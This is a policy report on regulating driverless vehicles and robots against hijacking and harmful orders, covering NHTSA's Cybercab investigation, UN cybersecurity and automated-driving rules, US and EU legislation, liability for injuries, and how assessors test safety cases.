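Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla certified the cars by deciding that some federal standards don't apply to a car without a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars.

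One standard requires a foot control for the brakes. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, finds it hard to see how a car without pedals could comply. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the certification and required answers under oath by 30 October. Tesla's public response was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. NHTSA can still see the answers, but Austin can't check them.

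Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, says in Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) that the agency had made clear it expected makers of driverless cars to apply for exemptions. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, which may make Tesla's position easier to defend. The existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes.

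Zoox, which Amazon owns, did get an exemption. NHTSA (2026) released Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028, on the basis that it is at least as safe overall as a car that meets them all. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The company must also operate within authorisations that NHTSA can expand as the technology matures, so the agency keeps some control after the cars go into service.

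But in deciding on the exemption, NHTSA did not test how well the car drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA acknowledging that it has "no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human. A three-year, $5 million project will help develop the first such requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

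A driverless car can therefore meet every current federal standard without its maker showing that it resists hijacking. The pedestrian-braking rule due in 2029 will not change that. NHTSA can still press for a recall when a security flaw makes a vehicle unsafe, as it did with the Jeep in 2015, but only after someone has found the flaw.

### UN rules on security and updates

Two UN regulations fill much of this gap in the countries that apply them. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. An authority must first certify the manufacturer's system for managing security, for up to three years at a time, and then examine each type of vehicle.

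For each vehicle type, the maker has to assess the risks, usually with a TARA, then protect the vehicle and test the protections. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority, alone or with the maker, must also test a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the maker ignored any threat the regulation lists or didn't supply enough information. A maker can't withhold trade secrets, but it can ask the authority to keep them confidential.

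Besides hijacking, the threats listed in the regulation include false satellite signals and staff who abuse their access to the maker's servers. After the sale, the maker has to keep watching for attacks until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, and fix problems within a "reasonable timeframe". The regulation doesn't define "reasonable", so a fleet operator should put deadlines in its contract. The regulation also can't make a bankrupt company such as Fisker supply updates.

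Only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval. They must manage the risks from their suppliers, often through contracts, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The rules have applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. The maker must be able to prove which software version runs on each type of vehicle and whether an update affects that type's approval (itemis' *UNECE R156*). The maker must also protect updates against tampering, and a vehicle must return to its previous software or a safe state if an update fails. Without such a rule, a maker could get approval for a car with strong collision avoidance and then weaken that feature in a later update.

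China's compulsory standard for vehicle security, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. From January 2028, it will also apply to types approved earlier. It resembles Regulation 155 but specifies more of the tests. Fixed tests make vehicles easier to compare, but makers may neglect attacks that the tests leave out.

### Approving the driving software

The UN's vehicle forum voted on 24 June 2026 for the first global rules on automated driving systems, which are not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would block the rules. UN News' *New global rules clear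 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada instead backed a parallel text under a different treaty. It has the same technical content but is only a template that each country can choose to adopt into its own law.

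The maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this mainly with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. China told the UN body that its national version of the rules will be more detailed.

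The rules also cover foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the software is driving, which would stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel. However, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that choosing the destination and route falls outside the rules' definition of the driving task. Approval of a driving system therefore doesn't show that the operator properly controls who can send its cars on trips, so a city has to check that separately.

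Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar safety standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. A company will need authorisation for the vehicle and a licence to operate it with nobody in charge on board. Giving regulators false safety information will be a crime. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

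The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, one of two main bills in the United States, would require a safety case for each automated driving system, including a cybersecurity plan, with a final federal rule due by September 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). But Smart Cities Dive reported in January that the draft would let makers certify their own safety cases. Self-certification is the main weakness of the American system, and the draft would leave it in place.

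The bill would also override full or partial state bans on driverless cars, as long as the maker has a safety case (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*). Courts might then have to decide whether a state such as California could still suspend a company's permit. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026).

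The BUILD America 250 Act, which also contains the proposed rules on remote staff, would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial trucks and buses. It had much wider support in committee, but Holland & Knight doubted in June whether Congress would agree on broader rules for driverless vehicles this term. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

### H.R. 1608 and vehicle attacks

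Unlike those bills, H.R. 1608 is mainly about deliberate attacks. The House passed it by 400 votes to 15 on 17 November 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report to Congress on vehicular terrorism within 180 days.

The report would have to cover attackers' methods and motives, and future misuse of connected and self-driving vehicles, driver-assistance systems and ride-sharing services. It would also identify the kinds of places most at risk. The countermeasures listed in U.S. Congress' *Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act of 2025* (2025) include:

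- barriers and geofencing
- cybersecurity for vehicles
- systems that immobilise a vehicle or disable it remotely
- AI that flags suspicious driving as it happens
- cooperation with rental companies, carmakers and ride-sharing services
- police training and joint exercises

DHS would also have to describe how it protects privacy and civil rights. That matters most for the software that flags suspicious driving, which could lead police to stop many innocent people.

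The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee on 18 November 2025, and LegiScan's *Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no Senate action after that. The House Committee on Homeland Security hoped the bill would help protect the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, according to its *Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act of 2025* (2025). The World Cup is over, but if the bill became law this month, it would still produce a report about a year before the Olympics.

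The study seems worth doing at an estimated cost of under $500,000, though it has two weaknesses. The full report would be classified, with only an optional public summary, so many of the city officials who place barriers might never read it. The study would also cover only terrorism, which federal law defines partly by an apparent aim to intimidate the public or influence a government, but most recent ramming attacks had no ideological motive. DHS could make the study more useful by including attacks committed in anger or during a mental health crisis.

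### Technology from China and Russia

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted connected-vehicle technology from companies tied to China or Russia. The rule covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software that drives it. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also can't sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. The rule applies to passenger vehicles but not to heavier trucks and buses.

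The best argument for the rule is that ordinary security checks offer little protection against the supplier itself. If a government forced a carmaker to send a harmful update, every car would accept it because its signature would be valid. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and companies subject to it might be unable to refuse such an order or warn their customers.

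Critics answer that there is no publicly known case of a government using a carmaker to hurt people. The Chinese government calls such restrictions protectionism, and they do shield American carmakers from cheaper competitors. Replacing suppliers also costs money. A supplier's nationality is a poor predictor of ordinary security flaws, since researchers have taken over functions of American and Japanese cars too.

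On balance, the restriction on driving software seems justified, because one malicious update could affect a whole fleet and testers might not find it in advance. The case for restricting hardware that can't affect how the car moves is weaker, although such parts could still be used for spying. Buying either one from an approved country doesn't replace a security test.

The rule doesn't cover robots, so a hospital can still buy a Chinese humanoid that takes updates from its maker. Unitree's record shows why the hospital should ask who can access the robot remotely, and it should ask an American or European maker the same question.

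### European duties for robot makers

Robots fall outside the UN vehicle regulations, but three European laws cover many of them.

| Law | Start date | Duties most relevant to directed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Protect safety functions from tampering and foreseeable malicious attacks; keep a record of software changes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Sell products without known exploitable flaws; supply security updates; report flaws that attackers are using |
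| AI Act, for high-risk AI in products | Originally August 2027, with a delay to August 2028 proposed | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and resist manipulation |

The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with physical harm. It requires a robot's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a dangerous situation. Although makers of many other machines can assess their own products, an outside body must do the assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour.

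Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker must give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. This duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. From December 2027, makers will also have to provide security updates for new products for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A robot may work for ten years, so the five-year minimum could cover only half of its working life.

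The AI Act's date is the least certain. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a headline alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), this law has since entered into force. Makers should check the final text for the date and how it treats machinery, because the negotiators disagreed about whether robots should have to meet the AI Act directly or only through machinery law.

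A robot could comply with these laws and still obey its owner's harmful orders. The laws concentrate on accidents, foreseeable misuse and outside interference, and none sets a minimum rate at which a robot must refuse orders to hurt people. An assessor could treat a harmful order as foreseeable misuse, and RoboHarm's results make it hard to argue that such orders are too unusual to consider.

### Pledges and bills on armed robots

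In October 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm.

The pledge has no penalty for breaking it and doesn't bind companies that didn't sign. Ghost Robotics, another maker of robot dogs, had displayed one with a rifle the year before the pledge. The pledge also doesn't bind buyers, and in 2024 an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back.

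In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, that would have banned making, selling or operating armed robots and using a robot to threaten or harass someone. The bill exempted the military and its contractors and allowed bomb squads to use robots to dispose of explosives. It did not become law in that session. California legislators proposed a similar ban in 2024.

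The hardest question is whether to exempt the police. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Supporters of an exemption argue that sending in more officers would have led to more deaths. But an exemption would put armed robots on city streets, where an intruder or a malicious officer could misuse them. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. A ban with a narrow exception for bomb disposal seems the better rule, since situations like the one in Dallas are very rare and an armed robot is a risk for as long as the police keep it.

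Even a complete ban on armed robots would not cover a household robot that picks up a kitchen knife. Laws against assault already apply to a person who orders a robot to attack someone, but the robot's maker has no comparable duty to make it refuse.

### Who pays when a hijacked machine injures someone

The hijacker is liable, but the police may never identify them, and few hijackers could pay for serious injuries. The victim therefore needs a claim against a company or an insurer.

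A new European Union directive on defective products will strengthen victims' claims over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts consider weak cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. If a hacker exploits such a defect, the maker can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The maker may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

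In Britain, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This spares the victim a long dispute over software. But the law counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it. If a hijacker were steering it remotely, the insurer could argue that the rule doesn't apply, and the victim might have to rely on ordinary motor insurance or the industry's fund for uninsured and untraced drivers.

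American law varies by state. An injured person could sue the maker for an insecure design or the operator for careless security. Either company would probably argue that the hijacker's crime caused the injury. That argument is weaker if the attack was foreseeable, for example because a researcher had reported the flaw and the company hadn't fixed it. This gives companies a reason to fix reported flaws quickly, though it could also tempt some to discourage reports.

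Courts have offered less help to people who sue before anyone is hurt. Jeep owners sued over the weaknesses behind the 2015 recall, arguing that they had paid too much for their cars. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not shown a real loss.

If an authorised user gives a harmful order, the user is responsible, and the maker may share the blame if a reasonably designed machine would have refused it. Courts have had little chance to decide what a reasonable robot should refuse, but a city that licenses a fleet shouldn't wait for them. It can require the operator to carry insurance that covers hijacking, and it should check the exclusions, because some cyber policies don't cover attacks by foreign governments.

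### How an assessor tests a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two, as Inside Global Tech explains. An assessor's job is to look for ways the claims could be false.

Suppose the maker of a driverless shuttle claims that no outside command can make the shuttle drive into a person. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones that an assessor can test.

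| Claim | Maker's evidence | Assessor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Every command to move passes through the independent safety layer | Design documents | Send unsafe commands on a closed track in every mode, including maintenance and remote driving |
| The layer detects people in time | 300 trials without a miss | Find out who chose the trials, and add darkness, rain and partly hidden people |
| Nobody can switch the layer off remotely | A security firm's report | Confirm that the firm tested the current software, and have another team try |
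| The brakes stop the shuttle when the layer triggers them | Tests with new brakes | Repeat with worn brakes, a full load and a wet road |

The assessor should first check what the list leaves out. This list doesn't cover someone who steals the key used to sign updates, who might then replace the safety layer with a false update. Such a gap can be easy to miss in a well-organised document because every claim in it has evidence.

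Next, the assessor should choose some of the original test records and compare them with the maker's summary. A summary may leave out failed trials that engineers blamed on faulty equipment. The maker may have had a good reason to exclude them, but the assessor should see it.

The evidence also has to apply to the machine in service. If the maker tested version 4 and the shuttle now runs version 6, someone has to show that the changes didn't affect the result. The maker should also state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a single command bypassing the safety layer, so that it can't explain away failures as they occur.

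Many safety cases also depend on several layers of protection. With invented numbers, suppose the shuttle has three: its planning software, an independent safety layer and a remote stop. Each fails once in 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that all three accept updates signed with the same key, and that there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that defeats them all. If s is the chance of the shared flaw and f is each layer's own failure rate, the total is:

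P = s + (1 − s)f³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

The shuttle's protection now fails about once in 1,000 dangerous situations, 1,000 times as often as the first calculation suggested. Making each layer ten times as reliable would hardly change the failure rate, because the shared flaw causes almost all the failures. Giving the layers separate keys could remove most of the risk.

Testing is unlikely to settle whether the one-in-a-million figure is right, because supporting it at 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure. The maker's figure therefore rests on the argument that the layers are independent, and the assessor should spend much of the available time checking that argument. As with sensors, the useful test is to disable or corrupt each thing the layers share, including keys and accounts.

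The formula understates the danger of a shared flaw under deliberate attack, because an intruder who finds the flaw can use it every time. The flaw can also affect the whole fleet. If each of 4,000 shuttles had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, about four would have one. With a shared design, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 4,000 do. The average is four in both cases, but a city can cope with four compromised shuttles much more easily than with 4,000.
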